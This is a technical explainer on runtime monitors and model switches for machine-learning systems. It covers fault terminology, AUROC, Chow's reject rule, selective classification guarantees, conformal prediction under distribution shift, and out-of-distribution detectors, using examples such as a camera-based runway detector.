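# Self-aware switching between machine-learning models: predicting and detecting errors at runtime

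## What are a runtime monitor and a model switch?

A runtime monitor checks a machine-learning model while it is in use and assesses, for each input, whether the model's output is reliable enough for the rest of the system to use. A model switch is a rule that uses this assessment to either pass the output on or hand the decision to another model, a simpler controller or a person. Engineers use the two together when a wrong output could cause harm and testing before release cannot rule one out, as in self-driving cars, surgical robots and aircraft that land by camera. Some writers call such systems self-aware, meaning only that they estimate their own competence at a task, not that they are conscious.

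Neural networks need monitors because they learn from examples, which leaves engineers with no written specification to check them against, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field. Their inner workings are also hard to trace, the range of possible images is far too large to test, and a network can give a wrong output with high confidence. Monitors for ordinary software are little help because they apply rules to catch hardware errors and crashes, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*. A network can mistake a taxiway for a runway without either occurring.

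### One image, from camera to decision

An aircraft on its final approach, for example, might use a nose camera and a neural network to find the runway. The network is the primary model, meaning the one whose output is used by default. For each image, it returns a box around the runway, a label and a confidence score, such as 0.91. Confidence scores rank outputs from least to most likely to be right, but they need not be true probabilities. Of 100 boxes that score 0.91, far fewer than 91 may be correct. Other software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image, so a misplaced box leads to a wrong position.

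The monitor compares a score with a threshold. In the simplest design, the score is the model's own confidence. With a threshold of 0.70, the monitor accepts the box that scored 0.91 and rejects a box with a score of 0.55 from the next image. The switch passes accepted boxes to the flight software. When the monitor rejects a box, the switch discards it and a fallback takes over. Engineers choose the threshold before deployment, using images for which they know the right answer.

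This simplest design has a weakness: the score comes from the same network whose errors it should reveal. Mohseni and colleagues cite research showing that a deep network's output probabilities do not fully represent its uncertainty, so they cannot guarantee that a monitor will predict a failure. Designers therefore look for other evidence. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) lists four things to monitor: the inputs, the environment, the model's internals and its output. On the aircraft, a monitor might check that the image is not too dark, that the weather matches what the designers assumed, that the values inside the network resemble those it usually produces for good boxes, and that the box does not jump about from one frame to the next.

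Where a monitor gets its data affects who can build it and what it can catch. A monitor that reads only the input is independent of the model, so a separate safety team can develop it, but it has no access to that model's particular weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues consider input monitoring effective when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the model is reliably free of errors within them. Otherwise they favour techniques fitted to the specific model.

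### What can follow an alarm

Detecting a bad output is half the job, because the system still needs something to do next. There are four broad options:

- An alternative model answers in place of the primary one. It may have a different design or use another sensor. Some sensors are too slow or use too much energy for constant operation, yet a system can afford to consult them when the first answer looks doubtful.
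- A backup controller takes over. This is a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance or that the system checks as it runs, as in the Simplex architecture of control engineering.
- A person decides. A car may return control to its driver, which Ferreira and colleagues warn can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction.
- The system gives no answer. A program that sorts photographs can leave one unlabelled at little cost. A moving vehicle has to do something, and the usual substitute is an emergency stop, which may itself be unsafe on a motorway.

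Ashmore and colleagues add two simple stopgaps: using a fixed "safe" value or reusing the last good output. Either might be enough for an aircraft to handle a single bad frame, though the last good position quickly goes out of date at landing speed.

Backup controllers are harder to provide for vision tasks than for control tasks. A controller that keeps a robot arm within bounds can be simple because sensors in the joints measure the arm's angles. To avoid pedestrians, however, a controller must first detect them, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that in many practical cases no simple method can do that without machine learning. The backup may then depend on the same kind of model that triggered the alarm.

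### Before the output, after it, and over many inputs

A monitor can predict an error before the model processes the input. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes a monitor by Gurau and colleagues that uses observations gathered over time to predict how well a robot's perception will perform. A human operator can then take control when the monitor predicts poor performance. Kuhn and colleagues trained a similar predictor on sequences that led to disengagements, the moments when a self-driving car gives up control. Early prediction is especially useful when the fallback is a human, who needs time to take over.

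Detection happens later, after the model has produced an output but before the system acts on it. The monitor can then use the output and the model's intermediate values as well as the input, but there is less time to respond.

A model's error rate can also rise slowly, as when runway paint fades or a lens gathers scratches, even though no single image looks unusual. Engineers call a change in the inputs relative to the training data a distribution shift. According to Ashmore and colleagues, most measures for detecting it need many operational inputs, and timely detection remains an open challenge. An alarm for distribution shift is therefore a reason to inspect, retrain or withdraw the model, but a poor guide to whether the system should use the box the model has just predicted.

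### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until something activates it.

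Suppose the runway detector's training images included no runways with worn paint. That gap is a fault, which stays dormant until the aircraft approaches such a runway. The resulting misplaced box is an error inside the aircraft's systems. If the aircraft then leaves its approach path, that is a failure. If a monitor rejects the box and a sound fallback takes over, the failure does not happen, even though the fault and the error did occur. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault tolerance and distinguish it from fault prevention, removal and forecasting.

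Machine-learning researchers generally use "error" more narrowly, for an output that is wrong by the standard of the task. Many such errors are harmless. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive the same way it would have otherwise. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill someone. The number of wrong outputs therefore doesn't measure the number of accidents, and a monitor that catches most errors can still miss the few dangerous ones.

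### Missed errors, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor can miss an error by accepting a wrong output, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. The table uses invented numbers for a primary model that is correct on 900 of 1,000 inputs.

| Primary model's output | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 810 | 90 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 (missed errors) | 80 (caught errors) | 100 |
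| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The system uses the primary model's answer on 830 of the 1,000 inputs, so its coverage is 83 percent. Of those answers, 20 are wrong, which gives a selective risk of 2.4 percent, compared with an error rate of 10 percent without the monitor. The drawback is that more than half of the 170 alarms (right-hand column) are false.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides three of these cells by the total number of inputs. The share of caught errors is the safety gain (0.08 here), the share of missed errors is the residual hazard (0.02), and the share of false alarms is the availability cost (0.09).

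Each threshold produces its own table, and a stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right outputs rejected as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen wrong output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so random scoring would give about 0.5. The table's 100 wrong and 900 right outputs form 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the monitor orders 81,000 of them correctly.

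A monitor can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose the same monitor, which catches 80 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of correct outputs, is used with a better model that is wrong on only 10 inputs in 1,000. It catches 8 errors and raises 99 false alarms, so about one alarm in thirteen is real. The AUROC is unchanged because it does not depend on how common errors are. For such imbalanced cases, Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are real.

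Whether switching helps also depends on how the alternative model performs on the 170 rejected inputs. It must correct more errors than it introduces. If it is right on 50 of the 80 caught errors and 85 of the 90 false alarms, the whole system gets 945 inputs right, up from 900 without a monitor. If it is right on only 20 of the caught errors and 60 of the false alarms, the total falls to 890.

### Three things a monitor can check

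Researchers in different fields have built monitors for different targets, and the names are easy to confuse. Dario and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain, the training distribution and the scope of the model. They tested one monitor of each kind on runway images.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined landing cone with a roll angle of no more than 10 degrees to either side. An image taken while the aircraft banks at 15 degrees is outside the ODD, even if it is sharp. An ODD monitor can usually detect this by comparing position and attitude readings with a list of fixed limits, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

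An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike inputs drawn from the model's training distribution. For example, an aircraft may be making a correct approach in clear daylight with an out-of-focus camera. The flight conditions are all permitted, but the blurred image is unlike any in a training set of sharp images. The OOD monitor of Dario and colleagues measures properties of an image, such as its brightness and how many edges it contains, and raises an alarm when a value is at either extreme of the range found in training.

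An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one on which a given model fails, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Here the approach is correct, the image is sharp and the runway looks like dozens in the training set, but the network draws the box too far to the left. The task determines what counts as a failure. Dario and colleagues accept a box only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70 percent of the area the two cover together. Their OMS monitor compares values from inside the network with values recorded for correct detections.

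The three categories overlap in practice. A network may handle a blurred image well, in which case an OOD alarm is a false alarm, and it may fail on an image that looks familiar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard, and warned that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, by which a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input comes from. This standard is also more useful for switching, because two models trained on the same images share a training distribution but each has its own scope, and an alternative model can help only where its scope extends beyond the primary model's.

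The terminology is not yet standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features that its predictions have been shown to rely on. This criterion tests the basis for a prediction, so a prediction could fail it and still happen to be right.

### Early proposals

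In 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams for a grant programme on "robust and beneficial" AI. One project, led by Tom Dietterich, concerned learning systems that diagnose their own failure to cope with a new situation (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*). The institute also recommended $255,160 for Percy Liang of Stanford University (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). One of the three parts of Liang's proposal was detecting failures at execution time. The summary in the institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* describes tests that run during operation, detect when a model's assumptions no longer hold and "trigger a reasonable fallback".

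The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began work on machine self-assessment in January 2019 with its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports 90 percent accuracy in telling people from objects in such conditions, over more than 1,000 trips, and the other reports 99 percent over fewer than 100. Each car estimates its own accuracy, and the rider acts as the switch. The rider must weigh the second car's higher reported accuracy against its smaller number of trips, and any automatic switch has the same problem. DSIAC's *How's My Driving?* (2019), an article from a US defence information centre, called these systems "self-aware" in its headline, meaning that they could evaluate how well they were doing a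 task. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

In the same year, Ashmore and colleagues described three ways to engineer a system that tolerates an occasional wrong output. A monitor can check each output and have the model run again if the output is invalid. An aggregator can combine the outputs of several models, although Ashmore and colleagues left open how independent such models can be when they learn from the same data. A safety switch can replace an invalid output with one from conventional software. They wrote that using the switch requires the system to detect an invalid output and have a substitute available, even if the substitute is worse than a correct output from the model would have been.

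## When should a model withhold its answer?

Before a switch can pass an input to another model, it has to withhold the primary model's answer. The study of when to withhold an answer is called selective prediction, and it goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that knows how probable each class is. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and withholding costs d. Let p be the probability of the most likely class for a given input. An answer with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p, and no other class would cost less. Withholding costs d whatever the input. The system should therefore answer when

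1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d.

With d = 0.2, the system answers only if p is at least 0.8. When the penalty for using the fallback is smaller, the system should use it more often, so at d = 0.05 the threshold rises to 0.95. In a task with two classes, p is never below 0.5, so a fallback is never worth using if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

An input exactly at the threshold has an error probability of d. If engineers tighten the threshold slightly and the system rejects 1,000 more inputs near d = 0.2, it avoids about 200 errors. Engineers can therefore calculate an optimal system's error rate from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold.

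Engineers often have neither the cost nor the probabilities. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that disengages, where it is hard to assign a sensible cost. Engineers can instead limit the error rate among answered inputs, or set a minimum share of inputs to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both of these aims lead to the same kind of rule as minimizing expected cost, which is to answer when the input's own expected error is below a threshold and withhold when it is above, with only the threshold differing between aims. Under a 3 percent limit on the error rate, the system may still answer an input with a 10 percent chance of error, because easier inputs bring the average down.

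The probabilities are harder to get right because a network only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors. It reported better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class.

### The risk–coverage curve

Let g(x) be 1 when the system answers input x and 0 when it withholds. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Then, for a model f and true labels Y,

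coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs. The system answers only the 800 inputs with the highest confidence scores and gets 24 of them wrong. Coverage is 80 percent, and the selective risk falls from 10 percent to 24/800, or 3 percent. Answering 800 inputs chosen at random would produce about 80 errors, so the risk would stay at about 10 percent. The 200 withheld answers include 76 errors and 124 correct answers. This policy is therefore better than answering everything only if withholding an answer is less than 76/200, or 0.38, times as harmful as making an error.

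Repeating this calculation at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. In this example, a perfect score would rank all 900 right answers above the 100 wrong ones, so the risk would be zero up to 90 percent coverage and rise to 10 percent at full coverage. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between a real curve and this ideal the selective-classification gap. Here, the gap is 3 percentage points at 80 percent coverage. A better score cannot always close it, because some images are so ambiguous that their labels are partly unpredictable.

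In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can guarantee. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that the learner's candidate rules include the true one. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers only where those candidates all agree. Because the true rule is one of them, the answer must be right.

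Guaranteeing zero error reduces coverage, the share of inputs the model answers. With a finite number of candidate rules, the upper bound on the share of withheld inputs shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, such as all linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution of inputs that forces any learner with guaranteed zero error to withhold every answer. More favorable distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians, still allow useful coverage. However, real images have ambiguous labels, and nobody can check that the true rule is among a network's candidates, so later methods accept a small error rate.

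### How to choose a threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv devised an algorithm that adds such a guarantee to a network after training. It needs a confidence score, a target risk, a permitted probability of failure δ, and m labelled examples that engineers have set aside for this purpose, known as calibration data. It then searches for a threshold:

1. Sort the examples by confidence score.
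2. Set a trial threshold at the score of the example in the middle of the list.
3. Count the examples at or above the threshold and the errors among them.
4. Find the error rate b at which a sample of that size would contain so few errors with a probability of only δ/k. Here k is the number of trials, log₂ m rounded up. This b is an upper bound on the true selective risk.
5. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one. Each trial halves the part of the list left to search, and the search ends after k trials.

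Dividing by k compensates for the added chance, with each trial, that a lucky sample makes the model look better than it is.

The bound can be well above the observed error rate. The engineers observed 24 errors in 800 answers, a rate of 3 percent. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, k is 10 and the bound they can guarantee is about 5.9 percent. With ten times as many examples and the same error rate, the bound falls to about 3.8 percent.

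With δ = 0.001, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.9 percent over the draw of the calibration data. If 1,000 teams each calibrated the same network on fresh data, on average no more than one would get a threshold whose true risk exceeds its bound. The 99.9 percent is not the probability that a particular answer is right, and even when a 2 percent risk bound holds, some answers may be near-certain and others much weaker.

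In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the ResNet-50 network. They set a target error rate of 2 percent and δ = 0.001. On the "top-5" task, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses, the system answered 59 percent of about 25,000 test images with an error rate of 1.9 percent. When only the best guess counted, the system answered 26 percent of the images at the same target.

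### Softmax scores and ensembles

The algorithm works with any confidence score, but a score that ranks errors badly will leave little coverage. The simplest score comes from the network's last layer, which produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The softmax score is the largest result, here 0.867.

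*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this score is misleading as a probability but useful for ranking. A network trained on handwritten digits gave its wrong answers an average score of 0.86 and random noise an average of 0.91. But its right answers usually scored even higher, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

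A deep ensemble obtains a score from several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks as a default. The networks have the same design and train on the full training set, but each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. The ensemble outputs the average of their class probabilities.

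Disagreement between the networks lowers this average. In a task with two classes, suppose three networks give class A a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05. Each network is confident, but the average for class A is 0.59, so a threshold of 0.8 would withhold the answer. Five networks need five times as much training as one, and five times as much computation for each input. The method also fails to flag an error that all five networks make with high confidence.

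### Why a calibrated score can rank errors badly

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers, so that 80 percent of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. A calibrated score can still be bad at picking out errors. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and gives every input a score of 0.9, the score is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. Halving every score from a good monitor would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

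Better calibration may not improve selective prediction. Many corrections change the confidence scores but keep their order, for example by turning 0.91 into 0.75 and 0.55 into 0.40. At any given coverage, the system therefore answers the same inputs and makes the same errors.

The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change how some inputs rank by confidence, but the effect is small. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100 temperature scaling improved calibration but left the selective-classification gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap more, because averaging several networks changes the ranking.

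Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular methods for calibrating a model's confidence made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection had the same effect, because they lowered the model's confidence in right answers.

Whether calibration matters depends on how engineers set the threshold. Chow's formula compares the score with 1 − d, so the score has to be a true probability. If engineers choose the threshold using labelled examples, the score only has to rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct.

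### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels, such as "runway or taxiway", and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In the common "split" version, engineers start with a trained model and calibration data, say 999 labelled examples. For each example, they measure how poorly the right label fits, for instance as 1 minus its softmax probability. They take the 900th smallest of these values as a threshold. For a new input, the set includes every label whose value is no larger than the threshold.

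The set then contains the right label with a probability of at least 90 percent. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order (leaving ties aside), so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 900. The argument works for any model, however poor, although a poor model needs larger sets. Papers on the method call the 90 percent "coverage", but it is not the share of inputs answered.

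A switch could accept an output whenever the set has only one label, but the 90 percent guarantee would not apply to those outputs separately. In the earlier example, suppose every set contained only the model's own answer. The right label would be in 900 of the 1,000 sets, as required, but the model would be right on 97 percent of the 800 inputs with high scores and on only 62 percent of the other 200.

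Conformal risk control extends the method to losses other than missing the correct label, and keeps the average loss below a chosen limit. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that this average includes inputs the system doesn't answer. If withholding counts as zero loss, a system that answers 100 of 1,000 inputs and gets 20 wrong has an average loss of 2 percent, even though 20 percent of its answers are wrong.

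Selective risk is harder to control because it is a ratio, and changing the threshold affects both the numerator and the denominator. A stricter threshold can even raise the risk if it removes mostly correct answers. To address this, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) adds an allowance for how sensitive the chosen threshold is to individual calibration examples. Engineers can estimate this sensitivity by resampling their data. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two approaches, using one threshold to decide whether to accept an input and another to set the size of the label set for accepted inputs.

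### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

All these guarantees depend on some link between the data that engineers have and the inputs that arrive later.

| Method | Guarantee | Condition on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Lowest expected cost | The class probabilities are correct for each input |
| Unanimous candidate rules | No errors | The true labelling rule is unchanged and among the candidates |
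| Threshold chosen on labelled data | Selective risk below a bound, with a stated probability | Independent draws from the calibration distribution |
| Conformal prediction | Right label in the set at a stated rate | Exchangeable with the calibration data |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss below a limit | Exchangeable with the calibration data |

A guarantee can fail even when every input is familiar, because the mix of inputs can change. Suppose that 80 percent of the accepted images in the calibration data are clear, with an error rate of 1 percent, and 20 percent are hazy, with an error rate of 11 percent. The selective risk is then 3 percent. If hazy images come to make up 60 percent of accepted images, the risk rises to 7 percent, even though the error rate on each kind of image is unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the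 same failure for conformal sets, which contain the right label too rarely when harder groups become more frequent.

Changes in the images can also make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot measured the selective-classification gap on digitally corrupted photographs and on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system than the training data. The gap widened as the corruption grew more severe, leaving more high-confidence errors among the accepted inputs.

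Engineers could set a separate threshold for each condition, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, notes that such guarantees become uninformative when a group has few examples. For example, if the calibration data contain only 20 accepted images in fog and the model gets them all right, the binomial upper bound on its error rate at δ = 0.001 is 29 percent, even for a single trial.

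Another option is to reweight the calibration data. In the haze example, engineers would give each hazy image a weight of 3 and each clear image a weight of 0.5, which yields the correct risk of 7 percent. This works under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. The calibration data must also include every kind of input that will occur, because reweighting can't account for snow if none of the images show it.

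Recent work allows the distributions to differ, up to a limit. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes covariate shift and a known cap on how much more common any kind of input can become. Its procedure uses labelled calibration data and unlabelled new inputs, and certifies either both the selective risk and the coverage or neither. A policy that withholds every answer cannot be certified, because its risk is treated as infinite. The cap is still an assumption, and in the haze example it would have to be at least three.

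Recent conformal methods also address distribution shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled new inputs to estimate how far coverage may fall below its guaranteed level and to reduce that loss. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) used the model's own labels for the new inputs and derived a lower limit on how often the prediction sets contain the right label, provided the shift is bounded. In their image tests, the method recovered part of the lost coverage but produced larger sets. Larger sets are less useful for decisions, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that a system whose prediction intervals become too wide under shift needs a reliable way to abstain.

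Methods that receive feedback during operation can make weaker assumptions. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) obtains labels for a random sample of recent inputs and uses them to bound the selective risk in that period. The bound remains valid however often engineers check it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) allows an adversary to choose every question a language model receives. The system adjusts after each round using partial feedback, such as whether its answer was right. It aims to limit the share of wrong answers over the whole run, so errors may still be frequent for part of it. Both methods suit a question-answering service better than an aircraft on approach, where the correct label arrives too late, if at all.

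If nothing limits the shift and no labels arrive, a system can keep its error rate down only by answering less often. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier impossibility results that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or freedom to abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimous-candidates strategy, for example, abstains unless all the candidates agree. Its answers remain correct on a new mix of inputs as long as the true labelling rule has not changed, but the candidates may agree on very few inputs.

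## How does a monitor recognise unfamiliar inputs?

The guarantees of selective prediction weaken when new inputs differ from the calibration data, so a monitor needs to recognise such inputs. A classifier has to pick one of the classes it learned even when an image shows something else, so its answer does not reveal that the input is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors instead score how unusual an input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, which requires no examples of unfamiliar ones.

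### Changed appearance and new content

An input can be unfamiliar in its appearance or in its content. Under covariate shift, the appearance changes but the content does not, as when fog covers a runway. (This is narrower than the statistical sense of the term in the previous section.) Under semantic shift, the content is new, as when an image shows an object from a class missing from the training data. A classifier may label a foggy image correctly, but it cannot correctly label an object from a new class, because the correct label is not among its possible outputs.

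Simple measurements, such as the brightness and edge checks that Dario and colleagues ran on runway images, can detect some changes in appearance. But a lorry parked on the runway in clear daylight might leave those values in their normal ranges. Dario and colleagues point out that detecting semantic shift takes a method complex enough to interpret what an image contains. Many detectors therefore use what a neural network has already learned about images.

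### Energy scores

The softmax score depends only on the differences between a network's logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.867, and so do logits of 14, 12 and 10. The energy score also reflects how large the logits are. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the formula

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)),

where fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i. The first set of logits has an energy of −4.14 and the second −14.14. Training tends to lower the energy of the training images, so the detector treats a high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

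In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs produced almost the same softmax scores for a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, a monitor using the softmax score wrongly accepted 51 percent on average, and one using the energy score accepted 33 percent. Training the network further on a large collection of outlier images to raise their energy reduced the energy score's error rate to 3 percent, but this method requires suitable outliers in advance.

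The energy score takes little compute and works with an existing classifier. It fails when an unfamiliar input produces one large logit, because that alone makes the energy low.

### Distance from the training data

The last hidden layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and images of the same class tend to have similar features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far a new image's features lie from the average for the nearest class. They used the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

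D²(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here h(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and S is a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together.

The matrix matters because a deviation that is large for one feature may be normal for another. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 25, compared with 0.25 for an input 5 units from the average in the second alone.

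Lee and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network, with images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Using the distance in the last hidden layer, they detected 55 percent of these images, compared with 32 percent using the softmax score. They identified 96 percent when they also made a small calculated change to each input and combined distances from several layers.

The Mahalanobis method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features they tested did not. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape:

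1. Scale the feature list of every training image to length 1 and store it.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Measure its distance to the k-th nearest stored list. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted in their tests. All four methods used the same CIFAR-10 network.

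| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 60 | 54 | 9 | 28 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45 | 10 | 68 | 19 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 55 | 28 | 6 | 25 |
| Textures | 66 | 55 | 23 | 27 |
| Places (Places365) | 62 | 43 | 84 | 48 |
| Average | 58 | 38 | 38 | 29 |

Nearest neighbours did best on average but did not come first on any of the five sets. The Mahalanobis detector was the best on three sets and the worst on the other two. It missed about one in eleven of the house-number images but more than four in five of the Places365 images, so engineers who had tested it only on house numbers would have greatly underestimated its miss rate on Places365.

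The nearest-neighbour detector's performance also depends on how the network learns its features. With a training method that draws images of the same class closer together, the detector wrongly accepted 11 percent of unfamiliar images on average. It still accepted 39 percent of images from CIFAR-100, small photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but of other classes.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. If it has trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild an unfamiliar one badly. The usual score is the average squared difference between the n values of the input, x, and those of the rebuilt version, x̂:

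(1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

This detector works without the primary model, so it can check an image before that model runs.

However, an autoencoder can also rebuild inputs unlike any in its training data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained one on handwritten zeros alone. It rebuilt some other digits more accurately than at least 48 percent of the zeros in the test set. A threshold strict enough to reject those digits would also reject about half of the zeros.

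*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that an input can lie arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have a reconstruction error of zero. In a simple case, every training point has two equal coordinates, such as (0.2, 0.2) or (0.7, 0.7), so an autoencoder can store one number and output it twice. It rebuilds the distant point (100, 100) perfectly, but turns the nearby point (0.5, 0.7) into (0.6, 0.6), for an error of 0.01. The proof covers linear autoencoders and a simple non-linear one, and the paper's experiments showed the same behaviour with more complex data.

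One remedy is to check whether an input's compressed version is also far from those of the training images. When Denouden and colleagues added this distance to the score, results improved for eight of the ten digits used as the familiar class. With 8 as the familiar digit, the share of other digits wrongly accepted fell from nearly 100 percent to 63 percent, but with 5 it rose from 27 to 66 percent. Bouman and Heskes also concluded that distances between compressed versions do not always help.

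Another approach is to change how much the autoencoder compresses. With too little compression it can learn to copy any input, and with too much it rebuilds familiar images badly. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) recommends compressing as much as possible while still rebuilding familiar images well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes an autoencoder detector but warns against treating its reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

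### Records of neuron activity

A monitor can also record how the primary model's neurons respond to training images and raise an alarm when a new response falls outside the record. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a chosen layer for each class. The ranges for each class form a box. When the network assigns a class to a new input, the monitor accepts the answer only if the layer's values all lie within that class's box.

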